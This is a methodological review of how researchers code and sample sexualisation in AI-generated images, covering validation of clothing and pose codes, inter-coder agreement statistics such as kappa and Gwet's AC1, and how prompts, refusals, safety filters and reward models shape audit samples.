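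In the main experiments, Bernard et al. recorded the N170, an electrical brain response about 170 milliseconds after a picture appears. It is normally larger for upside-down bodies than for upright ones, but most objects don't produce this difference. They treated the absence of the difference as a sign that viewers were processing a body like an object.

In the first experiment, which used only neutral poses, the difference appeared whether the models wore a T-shirt and jeans or a swimsuit. In the other two experiments, it appeared for neutral poses but not suggestive ones, for both men and women. The last experiment matched the poses for asymmetry, which answers one of the main objections to the 2012 study.

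After exclusions, the three experiments had only 21, 20 and 19 participants. Each person saw every condition, so samples this small can detect large effects, but they could easily miss a modest effect of clothing. The small number of pictures is a bigger problem. The first experiment used pictures of two men and two women, and showed each picture 60 times upright and 60 times upside down. Repetition makes the measured response to those pictures more precise, but it doesn't show that other pictures would have the same effect. Zogmaister and colleagues' results show how much the choice of pictures can matter.

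The suggestive poses also included touching near the genitals, which the neutral ones did not. Bernard et al. doubt that touch caused the result, because an earlier study found the same pattern for sexualised models who didn't touch themselves.

Revealing clothes did increase the overall size of the N170 brain response, by about 2.1 microvolts across the experiments, compared with 0.25 for suggestive poses. Bernard et al. interpret this increase as arousal. Their study therefore shows only that clothing did not remove the difference between responses to upright and upside-down bodies, not that viewers ignore clothing.

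These results fit poorly with Hatton and Trautner's scale, which gives clothing up to 5 points and pose up to 2. Changing from a T-shirt and jeans into a swimsuit would add 3 or 4 points, while adopting one of the suggestive poses would probably add 2 or 3, mostly for touch. But the change in pose had the larger effect on how people rated the pictures.

A woman standing neutrally in a swimsuit and a woman posing suggestively in a T-shirt and jeans would get similar scores on the scale. But if the effects of clothing and posture simply add up, which is consistent with the ratings, viewers would rate the woman in the swimsuit about 2.3 out of 7 on average and the woman in jeans about 4.2.

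Results from 43 people and two models are not enough to justify reversing the weights. A milder suggestive pose or more revealing clothes could have changed the order. But there is little reason to let clothing make up most of a total score.

### Ten women in a shirt and a bra

Testing codes against viewers' judgements is easier with a standard set of pictures. Ruzzante, Monachesi and colleagues created one, SOBEM, because the field lacked controlled images (*The Sexual OBjectification and EMotion database*, 2021).

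Ruzzante and colleagues' image set contains 28 photographs of each of ten white women, all shown from the waist up. Each woman wears a black shirt that covers her chest in half of her photographs and a black bra in the other half. She looks neutral, happy, sad or angry, and her hair is tied back or loose. Ruzzante and colleagues had 134 people judge the pictures for emotions and for social qualities related to objectification. Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) describe the set in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* and used it to test CLIP models, which match images with text.

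Because the same woman appears in both outfits, differences between women's faces or figures can't explain a change in ratings. Researchers can use the set to check whether a clothing code tracks viewers' judgements and whether the effect of clothing depends on facial expression.

Researchers can't use SOBEM to validate much else. It has no reclining figures, faceless crops or full-length shots, so they can't test most codes for posture and framing on it. It has no men, so they can't use it to check whether a bare chest means the same thing on a man as on a woman. Its 280 photographs show only ten women, all of one ethnicity, so a code that works on them might fail for women with darker skin.

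The set is also too easy, because a program that measured only exposed skin could probably sort nearly all the pictures into the right halves. That program would miss a clothed woman in a suggestive pose. The set also labels the bra pictures "objectified", which assumes what viewers' ratings should test.

### When the person is generated

Collyer-Hoar, Rubegni and colleagues (2025), in *Suits as Masculine and Flowers as Feminine*, asked 111 people about gender expression in 216 AI-generated images. Participants tended to see the images as masculine, particularly those labelled androgyne. If researchers compare images by the gender word in the prompt, their groups may therefore differ from the ones viewers see.

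Collyer-Hoar and colleagues collected ratings of masculinity, femininity and neutrality, but not sexualisation. The "NSFW" ratings in *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* come closer to measuring sexualisation, but someone can find a picture unsuitable for work without thinking less of the person in it.

A fuller test could use Kellie and colleagues' design. Coders would score a varied set of default outputs, one group of viewers would rate how sexualised each person looked, and another group would judge each person's mind. The researcher could then see which codes predicted which judgements. An image generator could also produce many different people in each combination of clothing and pose, so the test wouldn't rely on two or four models. The researcher would have to check the images, because changing the clothes in a prompt may also change the person's face, body or pose.

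When viewers rate the mind of a woman in a generated image, it would be better to ask how intelligent or sensitive she *seems*, since people can answer that even about a character in a painting. If asked whether she can feel pain, a viewer who knows that she is artificial could truthfully say no, whatever she is wearing. If everyone answered this way, a woman in a coat and a woman in lingerie would both get the lowest possible rating, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that clothing made no difference.

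A researcher could test whether knowing that an image is artificial changes the ratings by showing the same generated pictures to two randomly assigned groups and telling only one group that they were generated. If the informed group rated every figure slightly lower on mind, comparisons between the figures would still be valid. If the gap between sexualised and non-sexualised figures were smaller or larger in that group, weights estimated from photographs of real women might not apply to images that viewers know are generated.

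## Agreement between coders when sexualised images are rare

Even a well-chosen code is of little use if two coders apply it differently to the same picture. The usual measures of agreement give similar results when a feature is common, but when it is rare, one measure can show nearly perfect agreement and another poor agreement for the same two coders.

### Four measures

Percent agreement is the share of images that both coders coded the same way. It is easy to understand but partly reflects chance, since two people who answered a yes/no question by flipping coins would agree on about half the images.

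Three other measures correct for luck. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, give the formula that Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 share, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that coders could achieve beyond chance. The two differ only in how they estimate chance. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce. For two coders and a yes/no code, the formulas are:

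| Measure | Formula | Estimate of chance |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | A | None |
| Cohen's kappa | (A − C) / (1 − C) | C = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − (1 − A) / E | E = 2yz / (n(n − 1)) |
| Gwet's AC1 | (A − C) / (1 − C) | C = 2p(1 − p) |

Here A is the observed agreement, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of images that each coder marks "yes", and p is their average. For alpha, n is the number of codes (two per image), of which y are "yes" and z are "no".

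All three corrected measures equal 1 when coders agree perfectly and use more than one code. With two coders who mark similar numbers of images, alpha is almost the same as kappa. Alpha also works with more than two coders, missing codes and ordered scales such as Hatton and Trautner's 0–5 points for clothing. It is unrelated to Cronbach's alpha, which Wolfe and colleagues report.

Many content analysts want a coefficient of at least .80 and accept .67 for tentative conclusions. Others use the labels that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa, which run from "slight" (up to .20) through "fair" (.21–.40), "moderate" (.41–.60) and "substantial" (.61–.80) to "almost perfect" (above .80). *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these cut-offs were arbitrary. Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based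 tests*, criticise agreement thresholds in general as arbitrary.

### The same 94% twice

Suppose two coders look at 100 generated portraits and mark those in which the person appears sexualised. Both mark the same 2 images, each marks 3 that the other doesn't, and neither marks the remaining 92, so they agree on 94 images.

Each coder marked 5% of the images. If they had marked images at random at that rate, they would both have said "yes" to 0.25% of them (.05 × .05) and "no" to 90.25% (.95 × .95). Chance agreement is therefore .905, and perfect agreement would exceed it by .095. The coders' actual agreement was .94, which exceeds it by .035, so kappa is .035/.095, or .37.

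Alpha is nearly the same. The coders produced 200 codes, 10 of them "yes", so chance disagreement is 2 × 10 × 190 / (200 × 199), or .0955. They disagreed on .06 of the images, which makes alpha 1 − .06/.0955, or .37.

For AC1, chance agreement is only 2 × .05 × .95, or .095. The coefficient is (.94 − .095)/.905, which is .93.

Now suppose that each coder marks half of the images and they still agree on 94:

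| | Sexualised images rare | Sexualised images common |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders mark the image | 2 | 47 |
| Only coder A marks it | 3 | 3 |
| Only coder B marks it | 3 | 3 |
| Neither marks it | 92 | 47 |
| Percent agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | .37 | .88 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | .37 | .88 |
| Gwet's AC1 | .93 | .88 |
| Positive agreement | 40% | 94% |

Positive agreement, in the last row, is twice the number of images that both coders marked, divided by the total number of marks the two coders made. It excludes images that neither coder marked, so a large number of plainly unsexualised portraits can't raise it.

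In the rare case, the coders agreed on only 2 of the 8 images that at least one of them marked as sexualised. Yet both would report that 5% of the portraits were sexualised, and the matching percentages could falsely reassure a reader. If the researcher asked whether the sexualised figures were mostly women, or mostly came from one generator, the answer could depend on which coder's codes the study used.

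### Why default outputs resemble the rare case

Prompts that test a generator's default outputs don't request sexual content, and safety filters remove some of the sexual content that is produced anyway. At the 0.7% rate that OpenAI achieved for suggestive images from DALL·E 3, about two in three random samples of 60 images would contain none. If neither coder marked any image as sexualised, kappa would be undefined because its formula would divide zero by zero, while AC1 would be 1.00, which indicates perfect agreement.

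Images that people request can be very different from default outputs. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53% of the images it analysed from the chatbot Grok. A reliability coefficient from such a collection would be a poor guide to how the same coders would perform on default outputs.

Some codes are common enough in default outputs for kappa to work normally, such as bare shoulders in plain portraits of women. Low prevalence is mainly a problem for strong cues, such as lingerie, and for the overall judgement that someone appears sexualised. Including men can make the problem worse, because a feature that appears in 10% of images of women and none of men appears in only 5% of a balanced sample.

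### The case for and against AC1

Kappa can fall very low when a category is rare, which supporters of AC1 regard as a fault in kappa. *Translation, contextual adaptation, and preliminary evaluation of INCRESE-Norwegian Young*, a study of a scheme for coding personal stories of recovery, reports a kappa of 0.00 for one rare item even though repeated codings matched 98.8% of the time.

Kappa assumes coders might be guessing on every image, but honest coders guess only when they are unsure. Two coders who both say "no" to a man in a buttoned-up coat aren't agreeing by luck. Kilem Gwet, the statistician who devised AC1, therefore argued that chance agreement should never exceed .5. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that his formula keeps it below that limit. Kappa's estimate has no such limit and reached .905 in the rare case.

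Zhao and colleagues' experiment provides the best evidence for AC1. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew the right answers and could estimate how much agreement came from guessing. They assembled the judgements into 384 simulated sessions, each with 100 pairs of ratings. When the categories were split 99 to 1, true reliability averaged .56. AC1 was close, at .62, while kappa averaged .04. Kappa was too low even when the categories were split equally, at .37 compared with a true reliability of .55.

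When a session in Zhao and colleagues' experiment was split 99 to 1, nearly all the ratings concerned the common category. A pair of coders could score well overall without being able to recognise the rare category, which is the one that matters in a study of sexualisation. The bars they judged were also no harder to code when their category was rare, whereas the few portraits that might be sexualised are probably the hardest to code. Nor do the results clearly favour AC1. Simple percent agreement tracked true reliability more closely than any of the chance-corrected measures, although it was 13 percentage points too high on average.

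Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object to AC1's formula because it compares the observed agreement with the rate at which coders would *disagree* by chance. In the worked example, chance agreement for kappa was .905, so chance disagreement was .095, which is exactly the value the AC1 formula subtracted. AC1 therefore rises as a feature becomes rarer, even if the percentage agreement stays the same.

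AC1 can be high even when coders don't look at the pictures. If two people each marked 5 of 100 images at random, they would agree on about 90.5 of them, and their AC1 would be about .90. If one coder marked 5 images and the other marked none, AC1 would be .95, higher than for the two coders who marked 2 of the same images. Kappa would be about 0 in both cases.

The choice of coefficient can change which pair of coders looks more reliable. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* applied both coefficients to the same psychiatric diagnoses. For schizoid personality disorder, one pair of clinicians had a kappa of .600 and another had .737, but their AC1 scores were .840 and .820. Vach and Gerke warn against applying Landis and Koch's labels to AC1, as does *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.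 Similarly, a new codebook with an AC1 of .90 is not necessarily more reliable than an old magazine study with a kappa of .80.

The objections rule out reporting AC1 alone for a rare code. AC1 is a reasonable summary of agreement across all the images, most of which nobody would dispute, but it should be reported with positive agreement and either kappa or alpha. The table of four counts is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can calculate any of these measures from it.

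### What lies behind an AC1 of .93

In their codebook for AI-generated images, Döring and colleagues report an AC1 of .93 for whether a woman "appears sexualized", based on the 60 outputs they double-coded in the menstruation study. Agreement was perfect on whether a generator had refused the prompt and on whether a woman wore a dress or skirt, .96 on long hair, and .86 on smiling.

Going by these figures, the coders seem to have found it easier to agree about sexualisation than about smiling, which would be surprising. This could be explained if sexualised images were rare. The codebook entry doesn't give the share of women that the coders marked as sexualised, but an educational brochure about menstruation is unlikely to show sexualised women, so the share may well have been low.

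Suppose all 60 images showed a woman. If each coder marked two women as sexualised but they never marked the same one, they would disagree on four images. AC1 would be .93, but kappa would be −.03 and positive agreement would be zero. If half the women were sexualised and the coders disagreed on only two images, AC1 and kappa would both be .93.

The published coefficient fits both possibilities, so it can't show whether the coders ever agreed that a particular woman was sexualised. The 100 portraits in the worked example are invented, so the match with Döring and colleagues' .93 is a coincidence.

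The same arithmetic could explain the lower figure for smiling. Four disagreements in 60 images give an AC1 of .93 if the feature is very rare, but only .87 if half the women show it. The coders may therefore have disagreed about smiles no more often than about sexualisation.

The number of relevant images may also have been smaller than 60, because the coders used the sexualisation code only for images that showed a woman. Döring and colleagues have published their full codebook, so other researchers could repeat the test on a sample with more sexualised images.

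### Finding enough positive cases

A random sample of 60 images contains about three sexualised ones if the true rate is 5%. With so few, a single coding decision can change kappa considerably. In the worked example where sexualised images are rare, kappa would fall from .37 to .19 if coder B changed one of the two shared marks to "no", and rise to .52 if coder B marked one more of the images that coder A marked.

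A researcher who wanted 50 sexualised images from random sampling would need to double-code about 1,000. A cheaper method is to enrich the reliability sample, which means deliberately including more images that are likely to be positive:

1. One person looks quickly through all the images, say 1,000, and flags any that might be sexualised. This person should flag generously, since the purpose is to find candidates.
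2. The researcher takes all the flagged images, say 100, and draws another 100 at random from the 900 that remain. The random draw is necessary because the first person will have missed some.
3. Two other coders receive all 200 in random order, without the flags. They shouldn't know how many are likely to be positive, because that could influence how many they mark.
4. The researcher calculates agreement in the enriched sample, then estimates it for the full set by counting each unflagged image nine times.

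The last step matters because enrichment changes the coefficients even if the coders' skill stays the same. Suppose that each image has a correct code, and that each coder independently recognises 90% of the sexualised images and wrongly marks 3% of the others:

| Share of images that are sexualised | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94% | .53 | .93 |
| 50% | 88% | .76 | .76 |

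Enriching the sample with sexualised images raises these coders' kappa and lowers their AC1. A researcher could pass the .67 threshold for kappa just by adding such images, so a study should report both the enriched result and the estimate for the full set.

Researchers can also generate extra positive cases, for instance by naming a swimsuit in the prompt. These are useful for training coders but make the reliability test too easy. Default outputs are more likely to be borderline, such as an accountant with an unusually low neckline, and coders need to show that they can agree on such images.

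### Broad bands and single variables

Sexualised images were common on the *Rolling Stone* covers that Hatton and Trautner coded, so rarity was not a problem for them. They compared how each of them had sorted images from a random 10% of the covers into the three bands of their scale, and obtained a kappa of .972. With roughly 100 images in the sample, they probably disagreed about only one.

The bands are much broader than the individual codes. A note in the full article gives kappas for six of the 11 variables:

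| Variable | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Text | .887 |
| Body shot | .876 |
| Pose | .831 |
| Breasts or chest | .739 |
| Touch | .726 |
| Mouth | .722 |

All six are lower than the kappa for the bands, because a small difference in points usually changes an image's band only when its score is near a threshold. If one author gave Christina Aguilera's cover 20 points and the other gave it 18, both would still call it hypersexualised.

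Default outputs will often score near the lower threshold, where a single point for slightly parted lips can change the band, and the mouth has the lowest kappa of the six. The figure of .972 therefore can't be assumed to hold for generated portraits, even with the same two coders.

Hatton and Trautner were also unusually likely to agree. They wrote the rules together and jointly coded three randomly chosen years of covers. The second author then coded the rest, working closely with the first to settle any questions. This is a sensible way to produce consistent data, but it doesn't show that people who had no part in writing the rules could get the same results from the codebook.

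### Concrete codes and judgements

Coders decide whether a midriff is bare by looking for skin between the top and the waistband, but to decide whether a pose is suggestive, they must imagine how other people would interpret it. Two coders can notice the same arched back and imagine different reactions.

Hatton and Trautner's kappas mostly fit this difference. Agreement was high on whether a picture showed much more than the head and shoulders, which coders can see directly. It was lower where they had to judge whether touch was casual or provocative, or whether breasts were "somewhat emphasized" or a major focus. Text is an exception, because agreement was high even though recognising innuendo takes judgement. Most of the cover lines had nothing to do with sex and were presumably easy to code.

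Pose had a fairly high kappa, probably because Hatton and Trautner had turned much of the judgement into a list of postures. But the list also gives a point to anyone sitting in a chair. Replacing a judgement with visible details makes it easier for coders to agree, but it can make the code a worse measure of what the researcher wants to study.

A codebook could have coders first record the posture from a list, then judge whether it looks suggestive in that setting. If they agree on the posture but not on the judgement, the researcher knows that the disagreement is about interpretation and can add examples of the disputed poses to the instructions.

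### When coders share a bias

Coders can agree and still be wrong. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, when the bars were hardest to tell apart, pairs of raters who were mostly guessing agreed on the wrong answer for about 19% of items. Coders who share a bias could agree on wrong answers far more often, and without feeling unsure.

In a hypothetical sample of 100 generated women in identical fitted tops, 50 are slim and 50 have larger breasts. Two coders both mark the same 20 larger-breasted women as sexualised and none of the slim ones, so percent agreement is 100% and kappa, alpha and AC1 are all 1. Researchers would conclude that the generator sexualises women with larger breasts, when the difference came from how the coders see these women.

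No agreement coefficient can detect a bias that the coders share, because all of them compare the coders only with each other. Training can make the bias worse, since coders who discuss difficult pictures until they agree may settle on unwritten rules that reflect what both already assumed. This is a practical example of Nancy Bauer's objection that people who share an outlook recognise the same things as objectifying.

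Recruiting coders who differ in gender, age, culture and religion makes a shared bias less likely, though coders who differ in all four may still have learned the same stereotype. The researcher should compare how often each coder marks images of each group of people as sexualised, since two coders could mark the same number of images overall but mark different groups of women.

Some disagreements between such coders will come from mistakes, such as overlooking a bare midriff, and others from different standards. If a coder in Jakarta finds a sleeveless dress revealing and a coder in Berlin doesn't, more training might make them agree, but only by teaching one of them to apply the other's standard. Recording the dress as sleeveless and reporting the two judgements separately would be more informative.

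## Sampling default outputs across prompts and models

Even if two coders agree on every image, their results describe only those images. A researcher who reports that 30% of generated women have bare shoulders therefore has to say which images the figure covers.

Researchers can define a clear population by specifying the prompts, the generator and its version, the settings, and the period of collection. The pictures that Midjourney 6.1 returned for "a portrait of a woman" in March 2025 are a narrow but well-defined population. Researchers cannot sample "AI-generated women" as a whole, because nobody can list all the prompts behind such pictures.

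Researchers can draw prompts from an existing list. Girrbach and colleagues took 1,405 everyday activities from short descriptions that US crowd workers had written of things they had recently done, then added 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations. Their results describe the images generated from that list, where an activity such as making bracelets counts as much as any other, regardless of how often people ask for pictures of it.

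Researchers could instead draw on logs of what people type. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mentions one such log, DiffusionDB, which contains prompts from anonymous users. A sample from a log is closer to what users see. But logs can include requests for sexual content, which researchers have to remove before calling the remaining images default outputs.

### Where "default" ends

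Prompts differ in how much they leave to the generator:

| Prompt | What it settles | What the images can show |
|---|---|---|
| "a person" | Only that someone appears | Who appears, and how the generator presents them |
| "a woman" | Gender | How the generator presents women, if the researcher also prompts for "a man" |
| "a nurse at work" | Occupation, activity and most of the clothing | Pose, gaze, framing and any departure from normal work clothes |
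| "a beautiful woman" | Gender and attractiveness | Whether the generator adds sexual cues to beauty |
| A request for revealing clothes or a sexual pose | The feature that the researcher wants to count | Whether the generator complies |

The prompt "a person" specifies the least, but it can produce very uneven groups. In Weinmann and colleagues' portraits, only about 27% of the images for "person" showed men. Prompting for women and men separately solves this problem but makes gender the main content of the prompt, whereas a user who types "a nurse" may get a woman without having mentioned gender. A good sample includes both neutral and gendered prompts.

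Defaults are easier to identify feature by feature than for a whole prompt. A feature is a default if the prompt neither names nor requires it. "A full-length photo of a woman" specifies the framing but not her clothes, so a researcher can count bare shoulders as a default but not the visibility of her whole body. "A swimmer in a race" requires a swimsuit but not a particular facial expression.

The prompt "a beautiful woman" is a borderline case. It doesn't mention sex or clothes, so the woman's clothing is technically a default. But in Kellie and colleagues' photographs, the women whom viewers found attractive also tended to seem more open to casual sex. A generator that learned from similar pictures could add sexual cues when the prompt asks for beauty. This possibility is worth testing, but researchers should report these images separately from those for "a woman".

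### How much the wording matters

A University of Toronto study by Delaney Thibodeau and colleagues examined 300 images of athletes and non-athletes generated with DALL·E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. According to University Affairs' *AI bots push beauty stereotypes*, 120 of the images came from two prompts, one for a full-body portrait photo of a female and the other for one of a male. The prompts did not specify clothing, but because they asked for the whole body, every image that followed them would earn the point for a body shot on Hatton and Trautner's scale.

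University of Toronto's *New KPE study investigates the ideal body, according to AI* (2025) reports that images of females were more likely to show revealing clothing such as bathing suits, while males were more often shirtless. The two full-body prompts don't suggest a beach, so bathing suits in those images would be a default rather than a response to the wording.

The athletes also wore tighter clothing than the non-athletes, with 92.5% of them in tight clothes, according to the researchers' account on PsyPost. This makes pooled figures hard to interpret, because they depend on the mix of prompts. Overall, 87.5% of the females wore revealing clothing. If half the female images showed athletes, and all of those athletes wore revealing clothing, the rate among the non-athletes would be 75%.

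When the prompt was just "an athlete", 90% of the images showed men. A researcher who used only that prompt would therefore learn very little about how generators dress female athletes.

A smaller conference study, *The ‘Ideal’ Body According to AI*, used the same three generators to make 48 images, split evenly between athletes and non-athletes and between females and males. Again, the females wore more revealing clothing than the males, and coders rated the female athletes as more objectified than the male athletes. If the design was fully balanced, each generator produced only four images of each combination, such as female athletes.

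*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* tested words about appearance with 1,496 short prompts, such as "a man with grey hair". The prompts described men, women and non-binary people in positive, neutral or negative terms. The study used two generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, a model that its developers trained only on images marked safe for work. Each generator received every prompt once as written and once after a language model had expanded it, which produced 5,984 images.

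Sixty young social media users in the UK then rated 1,200 of the images, from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (NSFW). Three people rated each image. The researchers conclude that negative words raised the ratings regardless of gender, but their detailed comparisons are less uniform:

| Person in the prompt | Negative words compared with neutral | Positive words compared with neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Man | +0.44 | +0.58 |
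| Woman | +0.47 | +0.19 (not significant) |
| Non-binary person | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.19 (not significant) |

Negative words therefore made no difference for non-binary people, and positive words had the largest effect for men.

The direction of these differences also needs checking. The researchers used the statsmodels software package, which by default subtracts the first group's average from the second's, but their interpretation requires the opposite subtraction. Unless they reversed the signs before publishing, the neutral prompts had the higher ratings. Either way, words that mostly have nothing to do with sex were associated with differences of about half a point on a six-point scale.

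Some of the words do suggest sex, such as "alluring" and "voluptuous" in the positive list, and these take a prompt beyond most definitions of default. Others, such as "toned", "flabby" and "blemished", describe muscles, fat or skin. These traits can be shown more clearly on a person wearing less, so the prompt may encourage images with more of the body uncovered. Each prompt also began with "a full length realistic photo of", so the results may not apply to headshots.

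This study's headline claim that 22% of the images contained explicit content is too strong. The 22% is the share of ratings from 4 to 6, and a rater could give a 4 to a low neckline.

Reed, Dodson and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Images Portraying Nurses Through the Decades*, varied the period in their prompts instead. In October 2024 they gave Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Google's ImageFX the same 12 prompts: "nurse from 1920s" and so on up to the 2010s, "nurse today" and "nurse of the future". They collected eight images per prompt from each generator, 288 in total. They report the month they used the generators but not the version numbers.

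Coders marked 28.8% of the images as sexualised, but the generators differed widely:

| Generator | Images of women | Sexualised images | Sexualised share of women, if all sexualised figures were women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 100% | 52.1% | 52% |
| ImageFX | 97.9% | 17.7% | 18% |
| Adobe Firefly | 61.5% | 16.7% | 27% |

Firefly and ImageFX have almost the same overall rate, but Firefly produced many more men. If the sexualised nurses were all women, Firefly sexualised a larger share of its women than ImageFX did. Researchers who compare generators using a prompt that doesn't specify gender should therefore report results for women and men separately.

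The decades in the prompts also affect the result. Reed and colleagues' criteria for sexualisation included bright lipstick, heavy makeup and perfectly styled or curled hair, and after a pilot they decided that any one criterion was enough. Bright lipstick and set curls were ordinary fashion in the 1940s, so an accurate picture of a 1940s nurse might count as sexualised. The same styling would be more surprising in a nurse today, but only 24 of the 288 images came from the prompt about today's nurses.

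### Images that people request or post

The three research groups wrote their own prompts. Images from social media instead reflect what users wanted, what the service allowed and what people chose to make public.

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examines public conversations with the chatbot Grok on the social network X between 19 February and 27 March 2026. The researchers collected about 2 million conversations, of which 51,477 included an image Grok had generated. In about 3% of the image conversations they could analyse, Grok had produced a sexualised picture of a real person without that person's consent.

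This 3% depends on how many users asked for such pictures and how often Grok complied. A generator that never added sexual cues when given a plain prompt could have the same rate if enough users requested sexual images, and one with strongly sexualised defaults could have a rate of zero if it refused every explicit request.

AI Forensics' much higher figure of 53% counts people in minimal attire, so it isn't directly comparable with Fontana and colleagues' figure, which counts non-consensual sexualised images of real people from a specific period. Neither figure is an estimate of what Grok returns for the prompt "a woman".

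### Audits of the 2026 models

The evidence on recent models mostly concerns who appears in the images. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) measured gender and skin tone in images that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 generated from neutral prompts. It found that each model had a different "default human", though the people shown tended to have light skin.

*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared several generations of image models using prompts about occupations. The researchers used software to label each face as a man or a woman, and published only totals and charts to avoid misuse of the images. This precaution is reasonable, but it means nobody else can code the same images for clothing or posture. Researchers who are reluctant to publish images could share them privately with other research groups.

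*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, with three prompts for each scene. In one set, the neutral prompt asks for a person sprinting on a track. Of the other two, one asks for a Black person sprinting and the other for a white person. The neutral prompt measures the default, and the other two test whether the generator follows requests that agree with a stereotype or contradict it.

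Most of Dai and colleagues' detailed results come from Qwen-Image, an open model. The stereotype appeared in 52% of its neutral images and the opposite in 5%. Dai and colleagues began with 4,705 scenes and kept only the 1,831 in which Qwen-Image's neutral pictures leaned towards the stereotype, so 52% is not the rate for prompts in general. When they generated new pictures for 300 of the selected scenes from different seeds, only 61.2% of those scenes still leaned that way, probably because some had passed the selection by chance. A researcher who tries many prompts and reports only those that produce revealing clothes would have the same problem, and should generate new images for the final count.

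Explicit requests didn't always override the default. When all three pictures Qwen-Image made from a neutral prompt showed the stereotype, the model followed 97% of requests that matched the stereotype but only 54% of those that contradicted it. For example, when Dai and colleagues asked for "a woman mover", every picture still showed a man. Coders should therefore record each figure's apparent gender from the picture, not the prompt.

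Their three-prompt design would suit research on sexualisation. A researcher could compare images from the prompt "a woman at a party" with images from the same prompt plus a request for long sleeves and a high neckline. If the generator often left out the requested clothing, its default would be a bigger problem than images from the neutral prompt alone suggest, because users couldn't easily avoid it.

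### Refusals and other missing images

Dai and colleagues found that Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of the neutral requests, compared with 0.3% for GPT Image 2. Most of the missing images involved race, religion or profession, so the filters were probably reacting to sensitive topics and not to sexual content. Still, sending the same prompts to two models can produce very different samples.

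Suppose a researcher sends 1,000 requests, receives 788 images and codes 79 of them as sexualised. The rate among the images received is 10%. The rate for all requests would be 7.9% if none of the 212 missing images would have been sexualised, and 29.1% if all of them would have been. If only three images were missing, these two rates would differ by 0.3 percentage points.

The truth will seldom be at either end of the range, but safety filters look for sexual content, so the missing images may well include the most sexualised ones. Suppose that a model without a filter sexualises 10% of women and 2% of men, and that a filter then blocks 80% of the sexualised pictures:

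| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sexualised before filtering | 100 | 20 |
| Blocked | 80 | 16 |
| Images returned | 920 | 984 |
| Sexualised among the returned images | 20 (2.2%) | 4 (0.4%) |

The gap between women and men shrinks from 8 percentage points to less than 2. Most of the evidence for the gap is now in the refusals, 80 for women and 16 for men. Researchers should report refusal counts for each group, but these can't replace the images because a filter may wrongly block one group more often than another.

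Images can go missing at several stages:

| What happens | What the researcher receives | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The service rejects the prompt | A refusal message | The prompt and the message |
| A filter blocks the finished picture | An error or a black image | A block after generation |
| The service detects a problem and tries again | An ordinary picture | Any notice of a retry, though there may be none |
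| The researcher tries again after a failure | A picture after one or more attempts | The number of attempts |

A black image returned by a safety filter is especially easy to mishandle. If coders mark such images "not sexualised" because they show no skin, the outputs most likely to be sexualised are counted as negatives. Deleting a black image and generating a replacement also removes the evidence that the filter blocked an output, because the replacement has passed the filter.

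Whether a filter distorts the result depends on the research question. The returned images are the right population for studying what users see, but a researcher studying what the model has learned about women needs a model that runs without a filter, because a filter hides some of what the model has learned.

Researchers can also create differences between generators by changing the prompt for only one of them. Reed and colleagues found that Firefly needed another word in the prompt "nurse today", so they used "standard nurse today" for that generator alone. "Standard" could easily make a nurse look more conventional. A fairer comparison would add the word for all three generators.

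Girrbach and colleagues generated 3,217,000 images and removed about 29% of them, which showed no person, nobody of clear gender, or both men and women. These exclusions make sense for counting men and women, but in a study of sexualisation, the check for clear gender might also remove bodies without faces, and excluding mixed groups would lose the scenes that several of Goffman's categories require.

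### Hidden processing and added clothes

A service can also change an image without leaving a gap in the sample. As in the DALL·E 3 example, it may rewrite the prompt or steer a second attempt away from whatever triggered a filter. If a rewritten prompt adds "in professional clothes", the researcher will record a modest default that the image model might not have produced from the original prompt.

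In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, images received much the same NSFW ratings whether or not a language model had expanded their prompts. But those language models were small and had no instructions to make the images more modest or diverse, so a commercial service's prompt rewriter could have a larger effect.

More clothing doesn't necessarily mean less sexualisation. In *(Un)dressed*, Wallenborn describes an app that adds modest clothes to photographs of women on X but often also enlarges their breasts and cleavage. Users choose to run this app, so it isn't a generator's safety filter, but it shows why researchers studying filtered images should code body emphasis separately from clothing. A filter that adds clothing might lower the clothing score without changing the pose or framing.

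Other hidden steps can have the opposite effect. Developers use reward models, which score how good a picture is, to train generators and to choose the best of several pictures. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested the effect of maximising these scores by repeatedly adjusting the starting noise in three older models, SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α. The prompts were plain descriptions, such as one of a Black female holding a cellphone.

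With PickScore, a reward model trained on users' choices between generated images, the share of images that a classifier flagged as NSFW rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. Visible skin also increased more for female subjects. In some cases, clothes disappeared and poses became sexual as the score rose.

Abdel Magid and colleagues show that a step meant to improve quality can make pictures more sexualised, even when the prompt is plain and the image model is unchanged. They didn't test a commercial service, so their results don't show that any of these services works this way. A researcher who sees only the final picture can't tell whether such a step took place.

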